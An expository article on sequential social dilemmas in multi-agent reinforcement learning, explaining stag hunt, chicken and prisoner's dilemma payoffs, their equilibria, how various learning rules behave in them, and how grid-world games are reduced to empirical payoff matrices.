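# Sequential social dilemmas in grid-world reinforcement learning: how stag hunt, chicken and prisoner's dilemma incentives shape cooperation

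## The three games and the learning agents that play them

A sequential social dilemma is a game played over many time steps, usually in a small grid world, in which each player's own reward conflicts with the group's. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term. The team, at the AI company DeepMind, trained pairs of learning agents in two such worlds and recorded how the agents' behaviour changed with the conditions. The incentives come from three small games studied in game theory, called stag hunt, chicken and the prisoner's dilemma. The players are trained by reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error from rewards.

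### Four payoffs and four inequalities

In each of the small games, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). The games are symmetric, meaning that the payoffs don't depend on which player is which, so four numbers describe each game. Each player earns R (the reward) if both cooperate and P (the punishment) if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player earns S (the sucker's payoff) and the defector earns T (the temptation). The table of these numbers is called the payoff matrix.

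Leibo and colleagues count such a game as a social dilemma when it meets four conditions:

1. R > P
2. R > S
3. 2R > T + S
4. T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both

R > P excludes games in which two defectors do as well as two cooperators, since mutual defection would then lose them nothing. R > S excludes games in which a cooperator does just as well with a defecting partner as with a cooperating one, since exploitation would then do no harm. Condition 3, 2R > T + S, makes mutual cooperation the best outcome for the pair by excluding games in which they could do as well or better by taking turns to defect. Suppose R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, but T = 7. Two players who alternate, one defecting while the other cooperates, average 3.5 a round, which is more than the 3 they would get from steady cooperation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, once R falls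 below the average of T and S, players who randomise independently can also both do better than by always cooperating. In this example, if each cooperates with probability 5/6, each expects about 3.08 a round. Condition 4 excludes games in which cooperating is a best reply to everything the partner might do, because a selfish player would then have no reason to defect.

Greed is T − R when positive, the amount a player gains by defecting against a cooperator. Fear is P − S when positive, the amount a player saves by defecting against a defector. Both terms describe only payoffs. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, which applies them to cooperation among organisations, explicitly excludes any thought or feeling they suggest in ordinary English, and the same caution suits learning programs. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008) sort the three games by greed and fear in *Reinforcement Learning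 Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*. Chicken has greed without fear (T > R > S > P), stag hunt has fear without greed (R > T > P > S), and the prisoner's dilemma has both (T > R > P > S).

Each game has a story. In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together or each can settle for a hare, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone comes home with nothing. In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each would like the other to swerve. In the prisoner's dilemma, a prosecutor offers each of two accomplices freedom for confessing against the other; Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the prisoners. The canonical numbers of Leibo and colleagues are these, with the equilibria that the next paragraphs explain:

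| Game | R | S | T | P | T − R | P − S | Pure equilibria | Mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 | (C, D) and (D, C) | each cooperates with probability 1/2 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | (C, C) and (D, D) | each cooperates with probability 1/2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (D, D) | none |

One formula connects the columns. If the partner cooperates with probability p, defecting earns more than cooperating by

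p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S).

The advantage of defecting is the greed term weighted by the probability p that the partner cooperates, plus the fear term weighted by the probability 1 − p that the partner defects. With the canonical payoffs, this comes to 2p − 1 in chicken, 1 − 2p in the stag hunt, and 1 in the prisoner's dilemma regardless of p. A more cooperative partner therefore makes defection more attractive in chicken and less attractive in the stag hunt.

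### Equilibria, and which one is safer

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. It is pure if both players pick a definite action and mixed if they randomise. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is the better reply to either action, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both players would earn 3 instead of 1 by cooperating. In chicken, the best reply is the opposite of the partner's action, so there are two pure equilibria, in each of which the defector earns 4 and the cooperator earns 1. In the stag hunt, the best reply is to match the partner, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both pure equilibria. Chicken and the stag hunt also have a mixed equilibrium in which each player cooperates with probability p = 1/2. At that value, the advantage of cooperating over defecting, 2p − 1 in the stag hunt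 and 1 − 2p in chicken, is zero, so players are indifferent between the two actions. Each player then expects 2, which is less than mutual cooperation yields in either game.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, restates the definition of a Nash equilibrium in terms of learning. Agents are at an equilibrium if none of them can improve its behaviour by learning while the others are held fixed. He cautions that an equilibrium is a point at which an account of rational players is consistent, and that the definition doesn't guarantee that learners will reach one or specify which they will reach if there are several.

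The stag hunt has two pure equilibria of unequal worth, and game theorists compare them in two ways. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if no player earns less in it and at least one earns more. Mutual cooperation, at 4 each, payoff-dominates mutual defection, at 1 each. Risk dominance asks instead what a player should do knowing nothing about the partner. In a symmetric game with two actions and two pure equilibria of this matching kind, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is the best reply to a partner who plays each action half the time. Against such a partner cooperation earns (R + S)/2 and defection earns (T + P)/2. Cooperation is therefore risk-dominant when R + S > T + P, or after rearranging, when

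R − T > P − S.

The left side is what a player loses by being the only one to abandon mutual cooperation, and the right side is the same loss for mutual defection. In the canonical stag hunt, both sides equal 1 (4 − 3 and 1 − 0), so hunting stag and hunting hare both earn 2 on average against a partner who chooses between them with equal probability. Neither equilibrium is risk-dominant, so an experiment on this matrix cannot show whether learners drift towards the risk-dominant one.

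Other papers use different payoffs under the same name, which changes the incentives. The stag hunt of Garrido-Merchán has R = 4, S = 1, T = 3 and P = 3. R − T is 1 and P − S is 2, so hare is risk-dominant, and hunting stag is the better choice only if the partner does so with a probability above 2/3. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) puts a stag hunt on a 9 × 9 grid with payoffs of 4 for a shared stag, 2 for a hare whatever the partner does and 0 for a failed stag hunt. It describes hare as the risk-dominant choice, but by the test above the payoffs tie again, 2 against 2. A risk-aversion setting tips its agents towards hare by making a certain 2 preferable to an even gamble between 4 and 0. Both matrices also set T equal to P, so a hare hunter earns the same whatever the partner does. In the canonical version, a hare hunter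 earns 3 beside a stag hunter and only 1 beside another hare hunter.

### Playing once and playing again

In the games described so far, the players meet only once, so they can't respond to earlier moves or influence later ones. A self-interested player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma has no reason to cooperate. When the same two players meet repeatedly, their strategies can depend on what happened before, and each can reward or punish the other's earlier moves.

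Whether this is enough depends on the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. A payoff one round ahead counts γ times its face value, a payoff two rounds ahead γ² times, and so on. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. In the canonical prisoner's dilemma, steady cooperation is worth 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + …, or 3/(1 − γ). A player who defects gets 4 at once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is therefore at least as good when γ ≥ 1/3. In general, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P).

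Repetition can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma only if the players don't know which round is the last and can remember earlier rounds. If they know which round is the last, they defect in it. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, as the textbook chapter *Some Classic Simultaneous-Move Games* explains. This argument relies on the one-round game having a single equilibrium, so it does not carry over directly to chicken or the stag hunt. The players need memory because a strategy that ignores the past cannot punish defection. Even under these conditions, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, because defecting in every round is also an equilibrium.

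What an agent can learn also affects whether it cooperates. Many people learn to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but most of the learning models fitted to human play predicted that they would not. Izquierdo and colleagues report Erev and Roth's explanation that players in the models could learn which action to take but not which rule to follow, such as tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's previous move.

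### Agents that learn from reward

A reinforcement learning agent starts without a strategy and learns one from experience. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) set out the standard vocabulary in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*. The state is a full description of the world at one moment; on a grid it might list where every player and every apple is. The observation is the part of the state that the agent can see. At each time step the agent takes an action, such as stepping forward, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. A policy is the agent's rule, possibly random, for choosing actions from observations. The discount factor works as it does in the repeated game. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from that state if it follows the policy. With one agent and a fully visible state, this set-up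 is a Markov decision process; "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

An example from Garrido-Merchán shows how value works. An agent walks along a corridor of three cells. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering the right-hand cell brings a reward of 1 and ends the walk, and the discount factor is 0.9. From the middle cell, the agent either reaches the reward or stays put and tries again one step later, so the cell's value V satisfies V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, which gives about 0.98. The left-hand cell is one step further from the reward and is worth about 0.86, so the agent can choose which way to walk using these values alone.

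It has to estimate them, however, because nobody tells it the probabilities. Q-learning, one of the commonest methods, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of what it is worth to take action a in state s and act as well as possible afterwards. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. The bracket compares the agent's old estimate with the reward plus its estimate of what will follow from the new state. A table can hold the estimates for a three-cell corridor, but a grid world has far too many states, so a deep Q-network uses a neural network to compute the estimates from the image the agent receives.

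In the experiments by Leibo and colleagues, each agent saw a window of 16 by 21 cells, mostly ahead of it, and chose among eight actions: moving in four directions, rotating in two, standing still and using a beam. An episode lasted 1,000 steps. The agents acted entirely at random early in training and still picked a random action one time in ten by the end, so that they kept exploring. The discount factor was 0.99 per step, so a reward 100 steps away counted about 37% as much as an immediate one.

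### When the other player is learning too

A Markov game generalizes a Markov decision process from one player to several. The next state and every player's reward depend on the joint action, which is the combination of all the players' actions. Each player has its own reward function and, on a grid, its own partial view. The matrix games are the smallest Markov games, with a single state that both players see in full.

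*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) states formally that a Markov game, unlike a single-agent problem, has no single optimal policy, because each player's best response depends on the other players' policies. The canonical matrices also show this dependence. In the stag hunt, a player whose partner cooperates earns 4 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, but if the partner defects, the player earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The better action therefore depends on what the partner does, as it also does in chicken. Only in the prisoner's dilemma is the same action better in both cases, since defecting earns 4 rather than 3 when the partner cooperates and 1 rather than 0 when the partner defects.

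Against any fixed partner policy, the learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Garrido-Merchán considers a partner who plays tit-for-tat in a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5 and the other payoffs as above. The partner's next move is the learner's last move, so the problem has two states. With a discount factor of 0.6, the best policy is to alternate, defecting when the partner is about to cooperate and cooperating when the partner is about to defect. This gives a discounted return of about 7.81, compared with 7.5 for always cooperating. Tit-for-tat therefore fails to sustain cooperation here, but the threat of permanent defection would succeed, because it requires a discount factor of only 1/2.

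When an agent's partner is also learning, the partner's policy keeps changing, so the same action in the same state leads to different results over time. The agent's earlier estimates become inaccurate, and when it corrects them and changes its own behaviour, the partner's estimates become inaccurate too. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary. Q-learning provably converges to the right values in a Markov decision process with a finite set of states and actions and suitable step sizes, but that guarantee no longer holds when a second agent is learning in the same environment.

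An independent learner learns from its own reward and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Leibo and colleagues chose this design deliberately and describe it as a form of bounded rationality, in which agents do not reason about one another's learning. The environment changes as the other agents learn, but they wanted to find out what happens when agents follow a given learning rule, so this change was part of what they were studying. To keep the agents' experience current, they trained each network on a store of about 100,000 recent steps, or a hundred episodes. The agents discarded older steps, which recorded how their partners behaved before further learning.

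Theory is of limited help in predicting where such learners end up. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) notes that the relation between independent learning and equilibria in Markov games is not well understood, and that existing positive results typically rely on coordination between the learners or on processing their policies afterwards, neither of which is available to truly independent learners. *The Price of Paranoia* (2026) analyses one way cooperation can fail in a repeated stag hunt. Hunting stag gives a lower average reward than hunting hare when the partner's probability of cooperating is below a critical value, which is 1/2 with the standard payoffs. If drift in a partner's policy pushes the probability below this threshold, learners that use gradient ascent on their average reward do not return to cooperation, even though both would still prefer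 to hunt stag together.

### What a matrix leaves out

Cooperating is a single move in a matrix game, but on a grid it takes hundreds of steps, none of which is cooperative by itself. A step to the left may be the start of an attack or a way round a wall. Leibo and colleagues therefore apply the words "cooperate" and "defect" to policies rather than actions. The grid games also loosen the assumption that players choose simultaneously, because a player who sees a rival turning to take aim learns something about the rival's choice and can respond before it takes effect.

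Players in a grid world also have positions and can get in each other's way, which a matrix game doesn't represent. In a narrow corridor, a player may cooperate by standing aside to let the other through, or defect by blocking the way. Either takes some skill and some knowledge of where the other player is.

Punishing strategies in the repeated game assume that each player learns what the other did last round. In the grid-world games, an agent often lacks this knowledge because it cannot see a partner outside its observation window. It may see fewer apples and not know who took them. If its policy also depends only on the present observation, as in the 2017 experiments, it can respond to a past defection only when the defection has left a visible trace.

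Cooperation on a grid also comes in degrees. One agent may fire its beam at a rival twice in an episode, another forty times and a third two hundred times, but the payoff matrix includes only two kinds of behaviour, cooperating and defecting. A Markov game is a sequential social dilemma if its cooperative and defecting policies yield the payoffs of a social dilemma when they play each other. To show this, a researcher has to decide how little beam use counts as cooperating and how much counts as defecting. The agent that fires forty times may fall into neither class.

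## What independent learners do in each payoff matrix

A learner in a matrix game doesn't have to find, reach or block anything, so its behaviour depends only on the payoffs and its learning rule. Let Δ(p) be the advantage of cooperating over defecting against a partner who cooperates with probability p. This is the previous section's formula with the sign reversed. With the canonical payoffs, Δ(p) equals 2p − 1 in the stag hunt, 1 − 2p in chicken and −1 in the prisoner's dilemma.

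An independent learner adjusts its play based on the rewards it collects, without calculating Δ(p). In early work on Q-learning, Claus and Boutilier distinguished such learners from those that estimate the value of joint actions and model their counterparts' strategies. Learning rules differ in how closely an independent learner's adjustments follow Δ(p), and this difference causes much of the disagreement about what such learners do.

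### Learners that follow the advantage

Under gradient ascent, a player changes its probability of cooperating in proportion to Δ(p), because its expected payoff changes in proportion to Δ(p) as that probability rises. Suppose two players start with the same probability of cooperating and both change it by 0.1 × Δ(p) at each step, stopping at 0 or 1.

| Game | Δ(p) | Both start at 0.4 | Both start at 0.6 |
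|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 2p − 1 | 0.38, 0.36, 0.33 … reaching 0 at step 9 | 0.62, 0.64, 0.67 … reaching 1 at step 9 |
| Chicken | 1 − 2p | 0.42, 0.44, 0.45 … approaching 0.5 | 0.58, 0.56, 0.55 … approaching 0.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | −1 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, then 0 at step 4 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 … reaching 0 at step 6 |

In the stag hunt, the distance between the players' probability of hunting stag and 1/2 grows by a fifth at each step, so their starting point determines whether they end up earning 4 or 1 each. The threshold between the two outcomes depends on the payoffs. In Garrido-Merchán's stag hunt it is 2/3, so players who start at 0.6 would both end up hunting hare. In the prisoner's dilemma, the starting point affects only how long the players take to reach full defection.

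### Chicken with two policies and with one

The chicken row of the table holds only while the two players are identical. Suppose one player starts out cooperating with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4. The first faces a partner who usually defects, so it earns 0.2 more by cooperating than by defecting. The second faces a partner who usually cooperates, so it earns 0.2 more by defecting. After one step the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38, which strengthens both incentives, and by step 9 the first player always cooperates and the second always defects.

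A much smaller initial difference is enough to lead the drivers to a pure equilibrium. If they start with yielding probabilities of 0.60 and 0.61, their average moves towards 1/2 while the gap between them grows by a fifth at each step. For a while both seem to be settling at the mixed equilibrium. By step 20 the probabilities are about 0.31 and 0.69, and by step 26 the driver who started at 0.61 always yields. That driver then gets 1 and the other gets 4, an average of 2.5, compared with 2 each at the mixed equilibrium. Some gap is almost inevitable between separate learners, because they choose actions at random and so have different experiences.

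*A game theoretic framework for incentive-based models of intrinsic motivation* describes a similar split in a model of paired learners, with one equation for each player's probability of cooperating. An "exploiter" emerges when the agents' motives keep the game a game of chicken. When a motive to achieve changes how the agents value the payoffs, so that caution is always the better action, both become cautious.

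Researchers sometimes train a single policy to play both sides. The two drivers then can't develop different probabilities of yielding, because one number p describes both, and p moves to 1/2, as the chicken row of the table shows. Half of all rounds then end with exactly one driver yielding, a quarter with both yielding and a quarter with a crash. A shared policy could still assign different roles if the drivers had different observations, such as which side of a map they started on, but a matrix game has no such observations.

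This result assumes that the update credits each action only with the reward of the player who took it and treats the other copy as fixed. If the update allowed for the fact that raising p changes both drivers, it would climb the expected payoff of a player whose partner is a copy, which is

3p² + p(1 − p) + 4p(1 − p) = 5p − 2p².

The slope, 5 − 4p, is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so the policy would move to full cooperation. The players would then no longer be independent learners in the sense used here.

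### Satisfied players and lucky runs

Some learners compare each payoff with a standard of what is good enough, instead of comparing their two actions as a gradient learner does. In 2002 Michael Macy and Andreas Flache published a study of such learners in the stag hunt, chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, which Izquierdo and colleagues later replicated and extended. The players follow the Bush–Mosteller rule, from 1950s psychology. Each player's standard is its aspiration level A. After a round, the player computes a stimulus s by subtracting A from its payoff and dividing the result by the largest gap between A and any payoff in the game. If s is positive, the probability p of repeating the action rises by l × s × (1 − p), where l is the learning rate. If s is negative, p falls by l × |s| × p.

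Take A = 2 and l = 0.5 with the canonical payoffs. In all three games, mutual cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies both players, because in every other outcome at least one of them earns 0 or 1. Once both are certain to cooperate, each round confirms the habit, even in the prisoner's dilemma. Away from this point the average pull is towards a moderate level of cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players with the same p change it on average by an amount proportional to

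(1 − p)(0.5 − p − p²),

which is zero at p ≈ 0.37 as well as at p = 1. The corresponding resting point is 0.5 in both chicken and the stag hunt.

Chance can move a pair of learners from the resting point, a self-limiting equilibrium, to a self-reinforcing cooperative one. Macy and Flache called this random walk stochastic collusion. In the prisoner's dilemma, if both players start with a 0.37 probability of cooperating, successive rounds of mutual cooperation raise it to 0.52, 0.64 and 0.73, so each further success becomes more likely. The chance that such a run never breaks is only about 1 in 700, but the players can make many attempts.

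With l = 0.05, each mutual success would close only 2.5% of the remaining distance to certainty instead of 25%, so a pair would need far more luck to escape. Izquierdo and colleagues confirm that the dynamics depend strongly on learning speed and that fast learners quickly reach their long-run behaviour.

Aspirations have to lie in the right range, and Macy and Flache found that range to be narrow. The payoffs give its outer limits:

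| Game | Aspirations at which only mutual cooperation satisfies both | Outcome that also satisfies both just below that range | Chance that both cooperate in the round after one mistake (A = 2, l = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | between 1 and 4 | mutual defection | 37.5% |
| Chicken | between 1 and 3 | one yields, the other does not | 37.5% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | between 1 and 3 | mutual defection | 25% |

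Above the range, mutual cooperation itself disappoints and nothing holds the pair there.

The last column shows the effect of occasional mistakes, a weakness that Izquierdo and colleagues examine. If two players in the prisoner's dilemma are certain to cooperate and one defects by accident, that player earns 4, which reinforces defection and makes it 50% likely to defect again. The other player earns 0, and its chance of cooperating also drops to 50%. Because one mistake can undo what both players had learned, this kind of cooperation is less secure than the word "equilibrium" suggests.

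Chicken ends differently under the Bush–Mosteller rule than under gradient ascent, even though the payoffs are the same. With A = 2, the yielding driver's payoff of 1 falls below the aspiration level, so the unequal outcome doesn't last and the pair can reach mutual cooperation. Flache and Macy (2002) also obtained stochastic collusion with the Roth–Erev payoff-matching rule, after showing that both rules are special cases of one general model.

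### Q-learners without a memory

Q-learning differs again, because it keeps an estimate for each action and updates only the estimate for the action it takes. Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites studied reinforcement learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma in the mid-1990s. Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010), in *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration*, cite that work as evidence that this kind of Q-learning performs well in games compared with similar learners. They then explain mathematically how it behaves in every two-player, two-action game.

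Their learners have no memory, so each keeps only two estimates, Q(C) for cooperating and Q(D) for defecting. They are ε-greedy: they usually take the action with the higher estimate and occasionally pick at random. The team simulated two of them in the canonical prisoner's dilemma with ε = 0.1, a learning step of 0.0001 and a discount factor of 0. From the team's chosen starting estimates, the learners never settled, and their payoffs averaged about 2.75 and 2.45, not far below the 3 for steady cooperation. Gradient learners in the same game ended in mutual defection, earning 1 each.

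The players cycle between cooperation and defection because they rarely update their estimates for the action they don't currently prefer. With ε = 0.1, a player takes its preferred action 95% of the time and the other action 5% of the time. While both players prefer to cooperate, Q(C) moves quickly towards 2.85. Q(D) rises towards 3.85, because defecting against a cooperator earns a high reward, but the player updates it 19 times less often. Cooperation lasts until Q(D) catches up with Q(C). One player then starts to defect, and its partner's estimates fall. The pair alternates between mutual cooperation and one-sided defection for a while, and then the exploited player begins to defect as well. This lowers the first player's estimates, and both return to cooperation. The cycle never repeats exactly, and Wunder and colleagues classify it as chaotic.

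Low starting estimates lead to permanent defection. Suppose both players prefer to defect and each has nearly equal estimates for the two actions. Q(D) moves quickly towards 1.15 and Q(C) slowly towards 0.15. If the estimates start high, Q(D) soon falls below Q(C), and the player tries cooperating again. Applying the condition for permanent defection to these settings gives a threshold of about 1.21 for the starting estimates. Below it, Q(D) no longer falls faster than Q(C), so neither player comes to prefer cooperation. When the pair avoids permanent defection, the time it spends cooperating grows in proportion to 1/ε, so less exploration leads to more cooperation.

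These players cooperate because their estimate of the alternative is out of date, so the way they explore is part of the cause. They have not learned to reciprocate, since they can't remember what the partner did. Gomes and Kowalczyk (2009) point out in *Dynamic Analysis of Multiagent Q-learning* that other researchers had linked Q-learning with Boltzmann exploration to the replicator dynamics of evolutionary game theory. In Boltzmann exploration, the probability of an action rises smoothly with its estimated value. Replicator dynamics increase an action's probability in proportion to how well it performs compared with the others, so in the prisoner's dilemma they push towards defection at every p. ε-greedy exploration produces different dynamics.

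It also interferes with the division of roles in chicken. Wunder and colleagues used a version with R = 15, S = 1, T = 20 and P = 0. Their gradient learners reached a pure equilibrium, with one player yielding, but their Q-learners did so only sometimes. When the Q-learners kept cycling, they averaged at least 5.7, more than the 3.3 of the mixed equilibrium or the 1 that the yielding player earns in a pure equilibrium.

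### Remembering the last round

In *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023) studied two Q-learners that can respond to what their partner did in the last round. Each learner's state is the pair of actions both players took in that round, so it has four states and eight Q-values to estimate. The payoffs are R = 1, S = −b, T = 1 + b and P = 0, so greed and fear both equal b, which the team set at 0.2. The exploration rate was 1%. The team varied the learning rate α and the discount factor γ, and averaged 50 runs for each combination after discarding the first four million rounds.

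Their map has three regions, and the behaviour changes gradually where high cooperation gives way to full defection:

| Part of the map | Example | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| High cooperation | α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 | Both cooperate; after a defection both defect once, then cooperate again |
| Border of high cooperation and full defection | α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 | Mutual cooperation and mutual defection mix; players often tolerate a defection |
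| Full defection | α = 0.9, γ = 0.5 | Both defect, and they almost never rebuild cooperation |
| Low cooperation | α = 0.1, γ = 0.1 | Mostly mutual defection, with returns to cooperation that don't last |

In the high-cooperation region, both learners arrive at win-stay, lose-shift, a rule that repeats the last action after a payoff of R or T and changes it after P or S. If one player defects on a cooperator, both defect in the next round, receive P, and switch back to cooperation. The defector is punished with P instead of R for one round, and the punishment ends by itself. This makes this cooperation more robust than that of the aspiration learners, which one mistake could disrupt.

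A slow learning rate helps because each agent can cooperate reliably only if the other's policy is predictable. With a high α, a single recent reward overwrites much of what the agent had learned, and its preferences keep shifting. A high γ helps because the benefit of punishing comes later. Ding and colleagues compare two ways of treating a partner who has just defected. Retaliating once and then returning to steady cooperation is worth P + γR/(1 − γ). Continuing to cooperate with a partner who defects every other round is worth (R + γS)/(1 − γ²). With b = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, retaliation is worth 9 and tolerance about 4.3. With γ = 0.5, tolerance is worth more, 1.2 against 1. The two are equal at

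γ = [−(1 + b) + √(5 + 2b + b²)]/2,

or about 0.57. A second formula, α = b/(1 + b − γ²), supplies the limit on the learning rate, which is about 0.51 at γ = 0.9. Both lines fit the simulated map well at b = 0.2. Near the edges of the high-cooperation region the two players' rewards also drift apart, as one exploits the other's tolerance, while elsewhere they are nearly equal.

The low-cooperation region is harder to explain through incentives. For these payoffs, the threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation only if the discount factor γ is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which is about 0.17. At γ = 0.1, even the harshest punishment can't make cooperation worthwhile, yet agents still cooperate some of the time. This cooperation must come from the learning process itself, as it does for Q-learners without a memory.

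Later work supports the direction of both effects. *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) adds reputation to Q-learning and still finds less cooperation with faster learning and more with a higher discount factor. Meylahn and Barfuss (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, also studied pairs that remember the last round. They find that patience, slow learning and little exploration contribute to cooperation, but that the main cause is noise in the learning process, which doubles the final rate of cooperation to as much as 80%. They warn of a trade-off between making cooperation likely and reaching it in a reasonable time, so a short experiment could show defection in a pair that would eventually have cooperated.

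The strength of the dilemma, b, also matters. Zheng, Ding and colleagues, in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning: the impact of information perception* (2024), varied what two Q-learners could see. In one of their three arrangements, mutual cooperation was the only stable outcome at b = 0.1 and mutual defection the only one at b = 0.4, while at 0.2 and 0.3 the outcome depended on the starting estimates. The canonical prisoner's dilemma, rescaled so that R = 1 and P = 0, is harsher than any of these games, with b = 0.5, so these results can't be used to predict what happens under the canonical payoffs.

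Schaefer (2022), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, looked for a boundary that predicts, from the parameters of the repeated game, when pairs of Q-learners with one round of memory develop cooperative strategies that survive errors. The boundary also helped to predict cooperation among people in laboratory experiments, and the cooperation rates of people and Q-learners under similar conditions had correlations consistently above 0.8. This shows that people and Q-learners respond to the game's parameters in similar ways, but not that they learn in the same way.

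Memory helps only if it contains useful information. In *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) observe that early models often let a player see only its own previous action, which tells the player too little about its surroundings, whereas very detailed states are hard to learn from.

Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, tested this trade-off on a 50 × 50 lattice where each player saw how many of its k neighbours had cooperated. They used α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, values at which Ding and colleagues' pairs cooperate, and a milder dilemma with b = 0.1. With one neighbour, players defected except when exploring at random. With two, spells of cooperation lasted about 8 rounds and spells of defection about 20. Cooperation peaked at three neighbours and then declined, and with twelve,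 players rarely cooperated for more than one round at a time. These results are not directly comparable with those for an isolated pair, because players on the lattice don't have their own last action in their state, and because each draws its own neighbours, so a player's neighbour may not be responding to that player.

### Do independent learners always defect in the prisoner's dilemma?

Independent learners do not always end up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, though many introductions to the subject suggest that they do. The cooperating pairs described above were independent, since neither learner modelled the other's learning or received a share of the other's reward. Learners that follow Δ(p) without any memory do end up defecting, because Δ(p) is −1 whatever the partner does. So do memoryless ε-greedy Q-learners whose estimates start low enough, and Q-learners with a memory when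 they learn fast and discount future rewards heavily.

Players who meet a new opponent every time can't reciprocate, but they may still cooperate if they judge actions from a small sample. Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich (2021) studied populations in which a player who is reconsidering tries each action k times, against a new opponent each time, and adopts the one with the higher average payoff. With one trial of each action, cooperation looks better only if the cooperative trial meets a cooperator and the defecting trial meets a defector. If a share p of the population cooperates, this has probability p(1 − p), which is always less than p, so cooperation dies out.

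With two trials and the canonical payoffs, cooperation looks better in two cases. Either both cooperative trials meet cooperators and the defecting trials don't both do so, or one cooperative trial meets a cooperator and neither defecting trial does. The combined probability is

p²(1 − p²) + 2p(1 − p)³.

When p is small, this expression is nearly 2p, so cooperators multiply, and the population settles where the expression equals p, at about 28% cooperation. Arigapudi and colleagues prove more generally that the population settles between 28% and 50% cooperation when there is more than one trial and the gains from defecting aren't too large. The players misjudge the game, because defecting would give each of them a higher average payoff, but their mistakes leave the population better off than if everyone defected.

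Who learns with whom can also change the result. *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (2021) finds that gradient learners in repeated games typically fail to reach the best outcome when they stay in fixed pairs. The same selfish learners can reach optimal payoffs when they meet briefly in a large population and have some choice of partner. The standard set-up for showing that independent learners defect uses fixed pairs, so it is one of the less favourable conditions for cooperation.

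## How a grid world is reduced to a payoff matrix

The learners in the previous section played games with known payoffs. In a grid world, the rules fix the reward for an apple and the effect of a beam, but not the payoffs R, P, S and T. Researchers have to measure these by letting trained agents play one another.

### The formal definition

Leibo and colleagues define a sequential social dilemma as a triple (M, Πᶜ, Πᴰ). M is a Markov game, Πᶜ is a set of policies that count as cooperating, and Πᴰ is a set of policies that count as defecting. No policy belongs to both sets. Let V(a, b; s) be the discounted return a player can expect from following policy a against a partner who follows policy b, when play starts in state s. A cooperating policy c and a defecting policy d then give four values:

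- R(s) = V(c, c; s)
- P(s) = V(d, d; s)
- S(s) = V(c, d; s)
- T(s) = V(d, c; s)

These values form the empirical payoff matrix. M is a sequential social dilemma if the values from at least one state s meet the four conditions for a social dilemma.

The definition applies to the whole triple, so the same grid world can be a dilemma for one choice of Πᶜ and Πᴰ and not for another. Very different grid worlds can also yield the same matrix. The definition also assumes that both players earn the same in the same situation. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption by giving each player its own R, P, S and T, and calls a dilemma asymmetric if any of the four differs between players.

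A researcher sorts policies into the two sets by comparing a measure of behaviour α(π), such as beam use, with two thresholds. Policies that score between the thresholds belong to neither set. *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2024) uses the same construction.

### From trained agents to four numbers

The method for filling in the matrix is called empirical game-theoretic analysis. Du and colleagues describe it as fixing the agents' policies and averaging their payoffs over many simulations. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) describes the same technique as restricting the players to a choice between fixed policies, which in practice come from learning algorithms. Applied to a two-player grid world, it has six steps:

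1. Choose a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent fires its beam.
2. Set the thresholds for cooperating and defecting.
3. Train agents under different conditions, some likely to produce cooperators and others likely to produce defectors.
4. Stop the learning and play the policies against each other in every pairing: two cooperators, two defectors, and one of each.
5. Average the returns for each pairing over many episodes, until the averages settle.
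6. Test whether the averages satisfy the inequalities.

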